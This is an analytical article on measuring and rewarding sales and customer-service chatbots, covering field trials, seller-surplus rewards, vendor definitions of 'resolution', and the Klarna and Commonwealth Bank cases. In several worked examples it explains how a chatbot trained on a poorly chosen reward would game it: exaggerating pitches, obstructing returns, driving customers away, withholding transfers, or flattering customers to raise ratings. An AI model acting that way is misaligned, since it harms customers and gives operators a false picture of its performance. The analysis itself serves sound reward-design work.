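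Fang and colleagues could measure added sales more easily because they assigned shoppers at random after each had asked a question. Their figures imply that about 73 of every 1,000 shoppers with the chatbot bought something, compared with 60 of every 1,000 without it. The chatbot therefore caused about 13 of those 73 purchases, fewer than one in five.

Added sales also depend on what the chatbot replaces. If it replaces a notice that nobody can help, any chatbot may look good because the notice itself may annoy shoppers into leaving. In further experiments, the platform's chatbot and its human staff sold about equally well, so replacing the staff would have added few sales, if any. A chatbot that could pass customers to staff sold 11.5% more than staff alone, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

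Training with GRPO partly removes the problem of sales that would have happened anyway. When every conversation in a group starts with the same simulated customer, a customer who would buy whatever the chatbot wrote buys in every conversation, so the advantages are zero. Each conversation with a real customer happens only once, and if the company compares conversations with different people, a policy can get credit for sales to customers who were already the most likely to buy.

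Conversion becomes a less accurate measure of added sales when the chatbot chooses whom to approach. Suppose returning customers buy 60% of the time without an offer and 62% with one, while new visitors buy 5% of the time without an offer and 12% with one. A chatbot rewarded for conversion learns to approach returning customers, even though 100 offers to them add only 2 sales and 100 offers to new visitors would add 7.

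### A field trial on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial large enough to measure added sales. The trial tested Javo, a sales chatbot trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, on 100 websites in 14 industries from May to September 2026. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different groups. About 2.6 million saw no chatbot, 5.6 million could chat with Javo, and 5.7 million could chat with GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On 20 sites that already had staff answering chats, another 0.9 million could write to a human.

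Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo. Many of the sites came from his network of clients and agencies. He does not claim that the study had independent statistical review, registration or outside ethics approval.

| Javo compared with | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Revenue per visitor (85 sites) | +10.0% | +5.1 to +14.9% |
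| No chatbot | Conversion, all visitors | +8.0% | +4.1 to +11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversion, visitors who chatted | +21.6% | +16.9 to +26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2 to +22.6% |
| Human staff | Conversion, visitors who chatted | +0.5% | −5.0 to +6.0% |

The first two rows measure added sales because they include everyone in both groups. If 2.2% of visitors without a chatbot bought something, as the trial's plan assumed, an 8% rise is about 22 added buyers per 1,000 visitors who chatted. On the 20 sites with staff, about 113 of every 1,000 people who chatted with Javo bought something. These figures come from different sets of sites, but they suggest that Javo caused perhaps a fifth of the sales that followed its chats, close to the share on Fang and colleagues' platform.

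Javo and GPT-5.2 can be compared fairly using only the visitors who chatted, because the model couldn't affect who did. Both models had the same chat window, greeting, product data and safeguards, and visitors wrote their first message before either model produced any text. The shares of visitors who chatted were almost identical, at 8.07% and 8.06%. GPT-5.2 also received extra sales advice, which an independent trainer had 14 hours to write. Javo asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2. That may explain part of the difference in results, but the trial didn't vary this behaviour separately.

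The comparison with human staff is weaker because customers could see whether they were writing to a person or an AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Tannenbaum planned to report the difference across all visitors, with bounds that allow for this selection, but the results include neither. Javo meets both the planned limit of a 10% shortfall against staff and the 7% limit used in the results. Customers rated Javo 4.42 out of 5 and the staff 4.43. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

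Javo's extra sales don't seem to have led to more returns. Customers returned 4.0% of orders in the Javo group and 4.1% in the group without a chatbot, and cancellations and complaints were also slightly lower with Javo. Auditors who didn't know which model they were reading found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's replies and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. However, the paper appeared on 20 October, so customers who bought at the end of September had less than three weeks to send anything back.

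Some of the revenue figures are hard to reconcile. If Javo earned 10.0% more than no chatbot and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2 earned about 6% less than no chatbot. The margins of error are wide enough that GPT-5.2 may not have lost any revenue, but Tannenbaum doesn't report that comparison, even though the trial had both groups. The 16.9% is also surprisingly large, and Tannenbaum had expected a rise of 1 to 4%. Visitors who never chatted had the same experience in both groups, so the whole difference must come from the 8% who did. Javo sold to 21.6% more of them, which would raise total revenue by 16.9% only if chatters brought in 78% of all revenue or if Javo's customers also placed much larger orders. The results don't include order sizes.

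The comparison with no chatbot has another oddity. The paper gives one average for a typical site and another that weights sites by their visitors. Both are 10.0%, with the same interval to the last decimal, although the two methods would normally give at least slightly different results.

The trial's design is the right one for measuring added sales, and its finding that using a chatbot produced a gain over having none agrees with what Fang and colleagues found. The size of that gain and the large lead over GPT-5.2 deserve less confidence than a sample of 14.8 million visitors would normally justify, until an independent researcher has analysed the data.

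### Training on the seller's surplus

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, used the seller's surplus itself as the reward. Their agent, a language model with 30 billion parameters, offers three similar products to three buyers in separate chats. Each buyer can take only one product, and the seller can send seven messages in total. The products and list prices come from Amazon, and the seller's cost for each product is the lowest price it ever sold for there. Each buyer privately values each product at a random amount between 40% and 115% of its list price. The buyers are also language models, and they don't change during training.

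At the end of an episode, the seller receives

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{sold}} \left(\min(p_j, \ell_j) - c_j\right)}{\sum_{j} (\ell_j - c_j)}$$

where $p_j$ is the price agreed for product $j$, $\ell_j$ its list price and $c_j$ its cost. A reward of 1 means that the seller sold everything at list price or above. Unsold products add nothing to the top of the fraction but still count at the bottom. Breaking a rule, for example by quoting a price below cost, ends the episode with a reward of −1.

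On new products, the trained agent sold 64.7% of the items and captured 42.5% of the possible margin. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, sold the most items, 78.1%, but captured only 31.5% of the margin. All the general-purpose models sold more items than the trained agent but earned less margin, so ranking the sellers by conversion would put the trained agent last. The general-purpose models tended to accept early offers, and each early deal removed a buyer who might have paid more for a better product.

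The agent sold less early in training, when it learned to refuse low opening bids, but sales recovered once it learned to make counter-offers. Training also raised the share of sold products that went to the buyer who valued them most, from 54% to 69%. The reward has no term for matching products to buyers, but good matches allow a higher margin.

The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, captured 39.2% of the margin, and the agent's lead over it was small enough to be due to chance. The lead was clearer in six altered markets, such as one with five buyers and one with musical instruments, which the agent had never sold in training.

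Liu and colleagues measure only the seller's outcomes. However, they publish the full text of one negotiation over three video recorders, as it went before and after training, and include the buyers' valuations, so readers can calculate what each buyer gained.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | Pays $45.66 for the cheapest recorder, gains $0 | Pays $140 for the middle one, gains $7.60 |
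| Buyer 2 | Pays $100 for the middle one, gains $93.18 | Pays $240 for the dearest, gains $12.12 |
| Buyer 3 | Buys nothing | Pays $43.99 for the cheapest, gains $0 |
| All buyers | $93.18 | $19.72 |
| Seller | $47.60 | $225.93 |

The trained agent created more total value because it sold all three recorders and the most expensive one went to the buyer who wanted it most. The combined gain rose from about $141 to $246, but the buyers' share fell from 66% to 8%. Only Buyer 2, who had got a bargain from the untrained seller, did worse than before. Nobody paid more than the product was worth to them. This is a single example chosen as an illustration, so it can't show whether buyers lose on average.

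The simulation also fixes each buyer's valuation before the negotiation starts, so a false claim can't make a product seem worth more. Real customers learn about a product partly from the seller, and experiments on deceptive selling test how agents use that influence. The ranking of sellers may also depend on the buyers. Tannenbaum notes that a different simulated customer can change which model performs best.

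### The claim of a 43.2% rise in conversion

*SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor M, 2025) reports that salespeople who used the system of that name had a 43.2% higher conversion rate. The author works for Deepmost Innovations, the company behind the software. The study randomly assigned 217 salespeople either to a control group that used its usual tools or to a group that used SalesRLAgent as well, and covered 12,433 conversations over 90 days.

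The paper doesn't give the conversion rate in either group, the size of the groups, a margin of error or any data. The claim would fit a rise from 1% to 1.4% or from 30% to 43%. If the groups were equal in size and the control group sold in 5.5% of its conversations, as in the sales calls that Manzoor and colleagues studied, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 25% to 64%. Even that range is too narrow, because a few unusually good salespeople in one group could shift its average. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a difference this large, but readers can't check this.

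A higher conversion rate may also reflect fewer conversations rather than more sales. Some salespeople said that the software helped them recognise promising leads early, so they may have had fewer conversations with unpromising customers. The paper does not report the number of sales per salesperson, which would settle the question. It also omits returns and cancellations.

Even if the 43.2% figure is right, it is weak evidence about the effects of rewarding a chatbot for sales. SalesRLAgent estimates the probability of a sale after each turn and advises a human, and it is rewarded for the accuracy of those estimates. It learned from more than 1.2 million conversations written by GPT-4o, not from real purchases.

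### An accurate pitch and an exaggerated one

Suppose the phone company tries two descriptions of its unlimited plan, which customers can return within 30 days. With an accurate pitch, 20% of customers buy the plan, and 5% of those buyers return it. With an exaggerated pitch, 26% buy it, and 30% of those buyers return it. The table gives shares of all customers and the average reward per customer. All figures are invented.

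| Pitch | Sold | Kept | Returned | 10 points per sale | 10 per kept sale, −15 per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 19% | 1% | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Exaggerated | 26% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 2.6 | 0.65 |

Training will favour exaggeration if the company rewards every sale, but accuracy if it waits 30 days and subtracts points for returns. Even without the penalty, the accurate pitch would score higher because it leads to more kept sales, but only by 1.90 points to 1.82.

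The penalty matters more when some unhappy customers don't return the plan. Suppose 5% of buyers regret their purchase after the accurate pitch and 30% after the exaggerated one, but only a fraction $f$ of them return it. The average rewards are then

$$\text{accurate: } 2 - 0.25f \qquad \text{exaggerated: } 2.6 - 1.95f$$

The accurate pitch scores higher only if $f$ is above about 0.35. Without the penalty, it would score higher only if more than 88% of unhappy customers returned the plan. A larger penalty can compensate for unhappy customers who don't return the plan, but the company has to estimate how many there are, for example by asking a random sample of buyers whether they regret their purchase.

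The company should also check whether the chatbot can influence $f$. If the same chatbot handles returns, persuading one customer to keep an unwanted plan changes its reward from −15 points to +10. That gain of 25 points is larger than the reward for two new sales, so training would teach the chatbot to make returns difficult.

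## Measuring success in customer service: escalation, closure and resolution

The phone company also gives 2 points for avoiding escalation, because it can't directly record whether the chatbot solved the customer's problem. Companies use several substitute measures, which often give conflicting results.

### Six measures of the same conversations

Containment is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff, and the escalation rate is the share that end with one, so the two always add up to 100%. The resolution rate is the share of conversations in which the chatbot solved the problem. Repeat contact is the share of customers who come back within a set time, here seven days. Handling time runs from the first message to the last. A satisfaction rating is the score, usually from 1 to 5, that a customer gives afterwards. Closure means only that the conversation has ended,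 whether because the customer left, the chatbot closed the chat or a timer ran out.

The table shows 1,000 invented conversations with the phone company's chatbot.

| What happened | Conversations | Customers who return within 7 days | Average minutes | Ratings given | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot solves the problem | 520 | 26 | 4 | 104 | 4.5 |
| The customer gives up | 180 | 90 | 2 | 9 | 2.0 |
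| The customer asks for a human but gets no transfer | 100 | 64 | 5 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Staff solve the problem after a transfer | 150 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 4.4 |
| Staff fail to solve it after a transfer | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |

The chatbot solved only 52% of the problems, and 22% of customers came back within a week. Its other figures look good: containment is 80%, contained chats take 3.7 minutes on average, and customers rate the service 4.0 out of 5. The chatbot is rewarded even when it doesn't solve the problem, as happened in 280 of the 800 conversations that earned the 2 points.

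Handling time is misleading here because the customers who gave up had the shortest chats. If the company subtracted points for every minute, it would encourage the chatbot to drive people away quickly.

Repeat contact is a more useful measure, but it also misclassifies some customers. If the company counts a contained conversation as resolved when the customer stays away for seven days, the resolution rate is 62%. That figure includes 126 customers who never got help and didn't come back, and it leaves out 26 whose problem the chatbot solved but who returned with another question. The result also depends on the length of the window. A customer who was promised an 18-euro credit may not notice it is missing until her next monthly bill.

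### What an escalation rate can hide

A low escalation rate can mean that the chatbot solved the problem, that the customer gave up, or that the customer had no way to reach a person. A company can raise containment, the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person, by removing the button that requests one.

Bank customers were complaining about chatbots before language models became common in customer service. In June 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, which estimated that about 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described complaints from people who received wrong answers or couldn't reach a human. A bank that measured only containment would have counted a customer stuck in such a chat as a success. Many of the chatbots followed fixed rules or looked for keywords, so the report is weak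 evidence of how well current systems answer questions. The complaints also can't show how common these problems were, because most people who give up don't write to a regulator.

A high escalation rate isn't necessarily bad either, since some cases should go to staff. The phone company's chatbot can credit at most 25 euros, so it can't correct a 60-euro error. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 conversations need an employee. One chatbot transfers 110 of those and 90 others, while a second transfers 50 of those and 150 others. Both have an escalation rate of 20%, but the first transfers 92% of the conversations that need an employee and the second only 42%. To detect this difference, the company needs people to review a random sample of conversations, including ones that the chatbot did not transfer. Some laws also require companies to give customers access to a person, however well the chatbot performs.

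A fall in escalation is more convincing when customers also report that more of their problems were resolved. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both outcomes at ByteDance, their employer. They randomly assigned users to either the existing chatbot, which already used a language model, or OlaMind, a model they had trained by reinforcement learning. They recorded the share of sessions that users marked as resolved and the share that went to human staff.

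| ByteDance service | Sessions | Marked as resolved | Transferred to staff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% | 0.004 |
| Livestream support | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% | 0.006 |

Conversations also became over 20% shorter. If more users had been giving up, the share of sessions marked as resolved should have fallen, so the new model probably solved more problems. However, Gao and colleagues report changes instead of the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many people still went without help. A user can also be wrong about whether her problem is solved. In daily checks after the launch, the rate of invented or unsupported statements was "under 10%", and a customer who believes such a statement may well mark her session as resolved.

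### The case for containment

Containment is still worth having when the chatbot can solve the problem. The customer gets an answer immediately, including at night and on Sundays, and doesn't have to wait for an employee who speaks her language.

A chatbot that solves problems by itself can also help the customers who do need staff. Suppose 20 employees can each handle four chats an hour, or 80 in total, and 100 customers arrive every hour. The queue grows by 20 people an hour, so someone who arrives after three hours waits 45 minutes. If the chatbot solves 30 of every 100 problems, only 70 customers an hour need an employee and no long queue forms.

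Chatbots are also far cheaper than staff, as they were in Tannenbaum's sales trial. Suppose the phone company pays 0.10 euros for each chatbot conversation and 4 euros for each conversation with an employee. Its 1,000 conversations would cost 4,000 euros with staff alone. With the chatbot they cost 900 euros: 100 for the chatbot and 800 for the 200 customers who still go on to an employee. Even if all 180 contained customers who came back then talk to staff, this adds 720 euros, and the company still saves 2,380.

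So poor containment can look profitable even after the company pays for the repeat contacts. The larger risk is losing some of the 126 customers who got no help and stayed silent. If each customer brings in 150 euros of profit a year, the saving is gone once 16 of them leave because of the chat, and the support department's budget wouldn't show that loss.

### How vendors define a resolution

Companies that sell chatbots increasingly charge for each resolution, so their contracts need a definition of "resolution" that software can apply to millions of conversations. Conversations are hardest to classify when the customer stops replying.

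Intercom charges $0.99 when its chatbot, Fin, resolves a conversation. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "that helped", and "assumed" if she leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges the same for both. It acknowledges on its help page that assumed resolutions include customers who leave because the answer frustrated them. If Fin detects the frustration first and transfers the customer, Intercom charges nothing.

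Zendesk, a competitor, introduced a different scheme on 18 May 2026. After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, a language model reviews the conversation. If the model classifies the problem as solved by the chatbot, Zendesk calls the conversation a verified resolution and charges for it. If not, it counts as a contained resolution and is free.

| What the customer does | Intercom | Zendesk |
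|---|---|---|
| Falls silent after an answer | Assumed resolution, charged | Verified and charged if the model approves, otherwise contained and free |
| Leaves in frustration without asking for help | Assumed resolution, charged, unless Fin transfers her first | The same check as for any other silence |
| Asks for a human and gets one | Free | Assisted escalation, free |
| Returns to the same conversation for more help | Removes the charge, even in a later billing period | Not a resolution if she returns within the 72 hours |

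Both definitions have exceptions that would affect what a chatbot learns if they were used as rewards. Intercom doesn't count a resolution if the customer falls silent after a clarifying question, because Fin hasn't given an answer yet. This exception is reasonable for billing, but in a reward it would teach a chatbot to guess instead of asking clarifying questions.

In the earlier example of the customer who asks why her bill is so high, the chatbot addresses the right request 70% of the time if it guesses and 90% if it asks first. Suppose that 15% of customers leave when asked a question, and that half of those who receive a wrong answer leave without replying. Asking first then solves more problems than guessing (76.5% versus 70%) but gets credit for fewer conversations (about 81% versus 85%).

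Intercom can charge for a conversation with its chatbot, Fin, even when the customer asks for a human. If a company sets Fin to collect information before a transfer and the customer stops replying at that point, Intercom still counts a resolution. It also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the company designed to end with a transfer. The escalation then counts as a success, which suits problems that only staff can solve.

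Clients don't always understand these rules. At an event in May 2025, Intercom told clients that it wouldn't charge for a conversation in which an employee replied after Fin. A client who challenged the billing on Intercom's forum, in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), was corrected. Intercom still charges when an employee steps in if the customer has had an answer and hasn't asked for more help.

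Zendesk's check identifies some of the customers who give up, but it reads only the text of the conversation, so it can't confirm whether the 18 euros reached the customer's account. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* repeats the company's description of the check as independent, although Zendesk runs the model itself and earns money only when a conversation passes. The client therefore has good reason to check a sample, even though this incentive doesn't show that the model is lenient. The model judge in CXBench was often wrong when it passed a conversation.

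Zendesk has also changed how long it waits before judging a conversation. Under an older set of rules, *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, it judged conversations with its advanced messaging chatbot two hours after the customer's first message, unless the client chose a longer period. Visits through different channels or devices counted as separate interactions, so if a customer gave up on the chat and then phoned, the chat could still count as resolved. In its marketing, Zendesk now criticises platforms that log a resolution after a short fixed time.

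The phone company's 1,000 conversations show how much these definitions matter. Suppose 150 of the 180 customers who gave up left after an answer and 30 after a clarifying question. Of the 100 who asked for a human, 40 fell silent when the chatbot asked for more details first. If returning customers always open a new chat, 710 conversations count as resolved under Intercom's rules, although the chatbot solved nothing in 190 of them. The company therefore pays $1.35 for each problem the chatbot actually solved.

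Suppose that the 520 customers with solved problems and the 180 who gave up all stay silent for 72 hours, and the model approves 494 of the first group and 36 of the second. Under Zendesk's rules, that gives 530 verified resolutions and 170 contained ones. Until May 2026, the dashboard would have shown an automated resolution rate of 53%. It would now show 70%, because the rate includes contained resolutions, as Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains. The company warned clients that their rates might rise and still charges only for verified resolutions. But a team that rewards its chatbot or its managers for this rate would record a large improvement without any change in the service.

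For the same reason, advertised resolution rates are a poor way to compare vendors. Intercom claims an average rate of 67% across more than 7,000 teams, but its definition of a resolution includes customers who left without replying. Its reporting tool gives clients separate rates for confirmed and assumed resolutions. The confirmed rate is probably too low, since many satisfied customers leave without confirming that they were helped, but it at least requires some evidence from the customer.

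### What satisfaction ratings measure

Customer ratings may also mislead, because most people close a chat without rating it, and those who do rate it may not be typical. In the phone company's data, 20% of customers whose problem was solved gave a rating, compared with 5% of those who gave up. The 160 ratings average 4.0. If everyone had answered and each group's average had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about 3.6.

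A chatbot can widen this gap if it controls when the rating form appears. If it asks for a rating only after a customer thanks it, the average rating will rise even though the service has not improved.

Customers' ratings may also reflect the company's prices or rules. Suppose customers give 2.5 on average when they complain about a fee that the company is entitled to charge, and 4.5 otherwise. If these complaints make up 10% of rated chats in June, the average rating is 4.3. If a price rise increases their share to 30% in July, the average falls to 3.9, even though the chatbot answers as before. The company should therefore compare ratings within one type of request. A chatbot trained on ratings may also learn to tell customers what they want to hear, because doing so can earn it higher ratings.

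Ratings given at the end of a conversation also come too late to help the customer who gives them. Asking for a rating after every reply would annoy customers, so Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, tried to use end-of-conversation ratings to estimate how satisfied customers were during the conversation. They wanted to send the least satisfied customers to a limited number of staff while the staff could still help.

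Their model reads each exchange and predicts how much it raises or lowers the customer's satisfaction. The score after turn $t$ is the sum of these changes:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \Delta_t$$

Nobody had labelled the individual changes, so the researchers trained the model on pairs of whole conversations. In each pair, one customer had been satisfied and the other hadn't. The model received a reward of +1 if it gave the satisfied customer the higher final score and −1 if it didn't. This training changes only the model that estimates satisfaction, not the chatbot.

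The data came from 1,294 conversations with a commercial shopping service, 840 satisfying and 454 unsatisfying. Given one conversation of each kind from the test set, the model ranked them correctly 85.9% of the time. It also beat two existing methods when given only the early part of a conversation, and its lead grew as that part got shorter. The test set had only about 194 conversations, so the 85.9% has a margin of error of roughly five points.

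Liang and colleagues then removed one type of information at a time. Accuracy fell to 82.6% without the words of the conversation and to 78.3% without the customer's intent, such as a request for a refund. The model seems to depend heavily on what customers ask about, which fits the idea that satisfaction partly reflects the company's rules. Employees can still use such a score to decide whom to help first, but it would be unfair to compare two chatbots by it if one handles more refunds.

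The researchers hope to use their estimates to retrain the chatbot. Comparing conversations within a GRPO group would remove some of the effect of the topic. A more basic problem is that the study tested only whether the running total predicted the final rating. It never compared the estimated changes with customers' opinions of individual replies. If estimated satisfaction drops after the fourth reply, the cause may be that reply, or the customer may have just noticed an error in the second.

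### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made some of the best-known claims about a service chatbot. Klarna (2024) announced on 27 February that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. The assistant was available around the clock in 23 markets and more than 35 languages. Klarna said it did the work of 700 full-time employees and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

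Besides containment, the announcement reported customer satisfaction on a par with that of human staff and a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, and claimed that customers now solved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. OpenAI published the same figures, but it supplied the technology and wasn't an independent source.

These comparisons are hard to interpret. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would have taken 700 employees about 600 hours per person in a month. Staff may have handled several chats at once, the 11 minutes may have included waiting, or the assistant may have taken the quicker questions.

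The last possibility would affect the repeat inquiries too. Suppose that two-thirds of questions are easy and lead to a repeat inquiry 5% of the time, while the rest are hard and lead to one 20% of the time. Staff who answer everything would have a repeat rate of 10%. An assistant that answers only the easy questions, and does no better on them than staff, would have a rate of 5%, which could be mistaken for a 50% improvement.

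In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that this had lowered quality (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He now wanted customers always to be able to reach a human. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was testing a group of employees who could log in and work remotely, and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through outside firms.

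Many people took this as a retreat from AI, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month. The assistant's reported workload has continued to grow. In November 2025 he said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). By 2026 the company's figure had reached 1,000 employees, according to Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?*.

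These later numbers measure workload and cost. They could rise because the assistant solves more problems, because Klarna has more customers, or because people contact it repeatedly about the same problem. Klarna's own workforce fell from around 5,000 to just over 3,400 in two years, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, since many of its service agents worked for outside firms.

Siemiatkowski's admission is useful evidence because it went against his earlier message. It suggests that a company can give cost too much weight even when its published quality measures look good. But he was describing how managers organised the service, so his admission doesn't show that anyone trained the assistant on a bad reward or that the assistant itself gave worse answers than staff.

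### Commonwealth Bank's reversed job cuts

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The bank said that the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and conceded that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors when it decided that the jobs were unnecessary.

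Both accounts of the calls may be partly true. Suppose a bank receives 50,000 calls a week and its voice system handles 2,000, which leaves 48,000 for staff. If the total then rises to 53,000 and the system still handles 2,000, staff have to answer 51,000. Some of the additional calls may come from people the system failed to help. Each of these callers would count once as a contained call and once as new demand.

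The public dispute shows the danger of assuming that a call saves staff time whenever it ends without reaching them. It isn't enough to judge whether the technology worked, because we don't learn from it how many callers got what they needed from the voice system. Before cutting jobs, a bank can send a random share of callers straight to staff and compare how much employee time they and the other callers need over the following weeks, including repeat calls.

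## Setting weights on several goals

The phone company wants to sell plans, solve billing problems and save staff time, but training needs a single number for each conversation. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum, in which the company multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_n m_n$$

In the company's current reward, the first measure, $m_1$, is 1 if the customer has a newly bought plan at the end, and its weight, $w_1$, is 4. The second measure, $m_2$, is 1 if she has not reached an employee, and its weight, $w_2$, is 2.

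Each pair of weights sets an exchange rate between two goals. If a sale earns 4 points and an escalation loses 2, the company should accept the chatbot sending two more customers to staff for every extra plan it sells. Managers may have no opinion on whether a sale deserves 4 points, but they can usually say whether they would accept that trade.

Only the ratios between the weights determine which policy is best, so weights of 40 and 20 would favour the same policy as 4 and 2. A fixed bonus for every conversation doesn't change the best policy either, but a fixed bonus for every turn favours longer conversations.

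### When a transfer is worth its penalty

Suppose, in an invented example, that the accounts department can check whether a billing problem has been solved. Leaving sales aside, the company gives the chatbot 4 points for a solved problem and subtracts $c$ points for transferring the customer to an employee. A customer asks about an unusual charge that the chatbot has a 0.2 chance of sorting out, while an employee has a 0.9 chance. Keeping the customer earns the chatbot 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points on average, and transferring her earns 0.9 × 4 − $c$ = 3.6 − $c$. The transfer earns more only if $c$ is below 2.8.

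In general, if a solved problem is worth $w$ points, the chatbot should transfer the customer when

$$p_{\text{chatbot}} < p_{\text{staff}} - \frac{c}{w}$$

The current 2-point reward for avoiding escalation has the same effect as a 2-point penalty for escalating. With that penalty, the chatbot transfers this kind of customer whenever its own chance of success is below 0.4.

This rule lets the company compare its weights with its costs. If a conversation with an employee costs 4 euros and its penalty is half the reward for a solved problem, the company is valuing a solved problem at 8 euros. But if one customer in ten leaves after an unsolved problem, and each customer brings in 150 euros of profit a year, a solved problem is worth 15 euros in the first year alone. The penalty should then be about 1.07 points, and the chatbot should transfer customers when its chance of success is below about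 0.63. With a penalty of 2, it keeps customers when its chance is between 0.4 and 0.63, even though the better service from staff would be worth the 4 euros.

How the company credits its staff's work can matter more than the size of the penalty. If a solved problem earns points only when the chatbot solves it, a transfer earns nothing at best, while keeping the customer still earns 0.8. The chatbot then keeps the customer even if the penalty is zero and its chance of success is only 1%. A bonus of 1.6 points for each transfer would restore the threshold of 0.4. However, the chatbot would then also transfer customers whose problems staff can't solve either, because its reward would no longer depend on what happens after the transfer.

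### When it pays to give up

Many designers also subtract points for every turn, so that the chatbot doesn't waste the customer's time. Suppose the chatbot loses 1 point per turn and a further $F$ points if the conversation fails, and a certain problem takes six turns with a 0.6 chance of success. The chatbot loses 6 + 0.4$F$ points on average if it works on the problem, and $F$ points if it ends the chat at once. If $F$ is less than 10, it scores better by ending the chat.

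The break-even penalty for failure is the total penalty for the turns divided by the chance of success, so it is higher for harder problems. If the chance of success falls to 0.3, the failure penalty $F$ has to exceed 20 points before the chatbot should try to solve the problem. A company that sets $F$ at 12 based on typical problems would therefore train its chatbot to abandon customers with harder problems.

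Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) argued in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* that designers can treat all of dialogue design as optimising one objective function. They tried this on a flight-information service that had the option to end the conversation. As Frampton and Lemon describe it, the reward was a weighted sum of four terms: a penalty for the number of turns, the number of records retrieved from the database, a penalty for presenting them, and success. The penalty for presenting flights was zero up to a reasonable number of flights, then rose steeply.

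The system learned to ask for the origin, destination and airline before searching. If it found too many flights, it asked for more details, such as the departure time, and if it found none, it asked the caller to relax a requirement.

Whether the question about the airline is worthwhile depends on the weights. Suppose 40 flights match without an airline and 8 match with one, and each retrieved record costs 0.1 points. The question then saves 3.2 points in retrieval, so the system should ask it if a turn costs less than that. If a record costs only 0.02 points, the saving is 0.64, and at 1 point per turn the system should search straight away, provided that it can show 40 flights on a screen. On the telephone, the cost of reading out 40 flights could still justify the question. (These numbers are invented; the Levin experiment produced only one strategy, so it doesn't show how the result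 changes with the weights.)

No choice of weights would fix the success term, which counted a dialogue as successful if the system presented any flights. This was harmless in the experiment because the simulated callers were never misheard. With real callers, a system that misheard the city would earn the same points for reading out the wrong flights.

### Reading a published reward table

A modern reward can have many more terms. In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) trained a small language model as a support agent for bank customers. A second model plays the customer and earns points for misleading the agent. The agent must work out what the customer wants and choose one of six tools, which let it look up the account, list transactions, dispute a charge, check a card, move money or transfer the customer to a human.

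| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Message in the required format | +0.5 |
| Message that the software can't read | −3.0 |
| Right tool for the request | +1.0 |
| Wrong tool | −1.0 |
| Invented tool | −1.5 |
| No identity check | −1.2 |
| Main tool never used | −1.8 |
| Final score from a model judge | −2 to +2 |
| Call ended after the full sequence of steps | +1.0 |

Smaller terms reward speaking to the customer and reaching certain milestones, and penalise episodes that run past seven steps.

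The agent scores 3.5 points lower for an unreadable message than for a readable one, and 2 points lower for choosing the wrong tool than for choosing the right one. Giving format more weight seems reasonable early in training, because the software can't carry out an unreadable message. Once every sampled message is readable, the format term no longer affects training.

The points for the identity check are harder to defend. On the published numbers, an agent that disputes the right charge without checking who the customer is earns 0.5 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 0.3 points, and a good score from the judge would add to that. The total can therefore be positive, although Narayanan and colleagues write that the two deductions for skipped steps keep the signal negative however well the agent does otherwise. Even a negative total wouldn't guarantee safety, because an attempt that scores −1 still becomes more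 likely if the other fifteen in its GRPO group score −3.

The table treats a transfer to a human like any other tool. It has no penalty for using staff time, and it penalizes an unnecessary transfer as much as a missed one. Transfer is the right tool for 38 of the 78 kinds of request in the training data. If all 78 were equally common, an agent guessing without knowing what the customer wants would be right 49% of the time if it transferred her and 24% of the time if it disputed a charge, the next-best guess. An early version transferred customers who wanted to dispute a charge.

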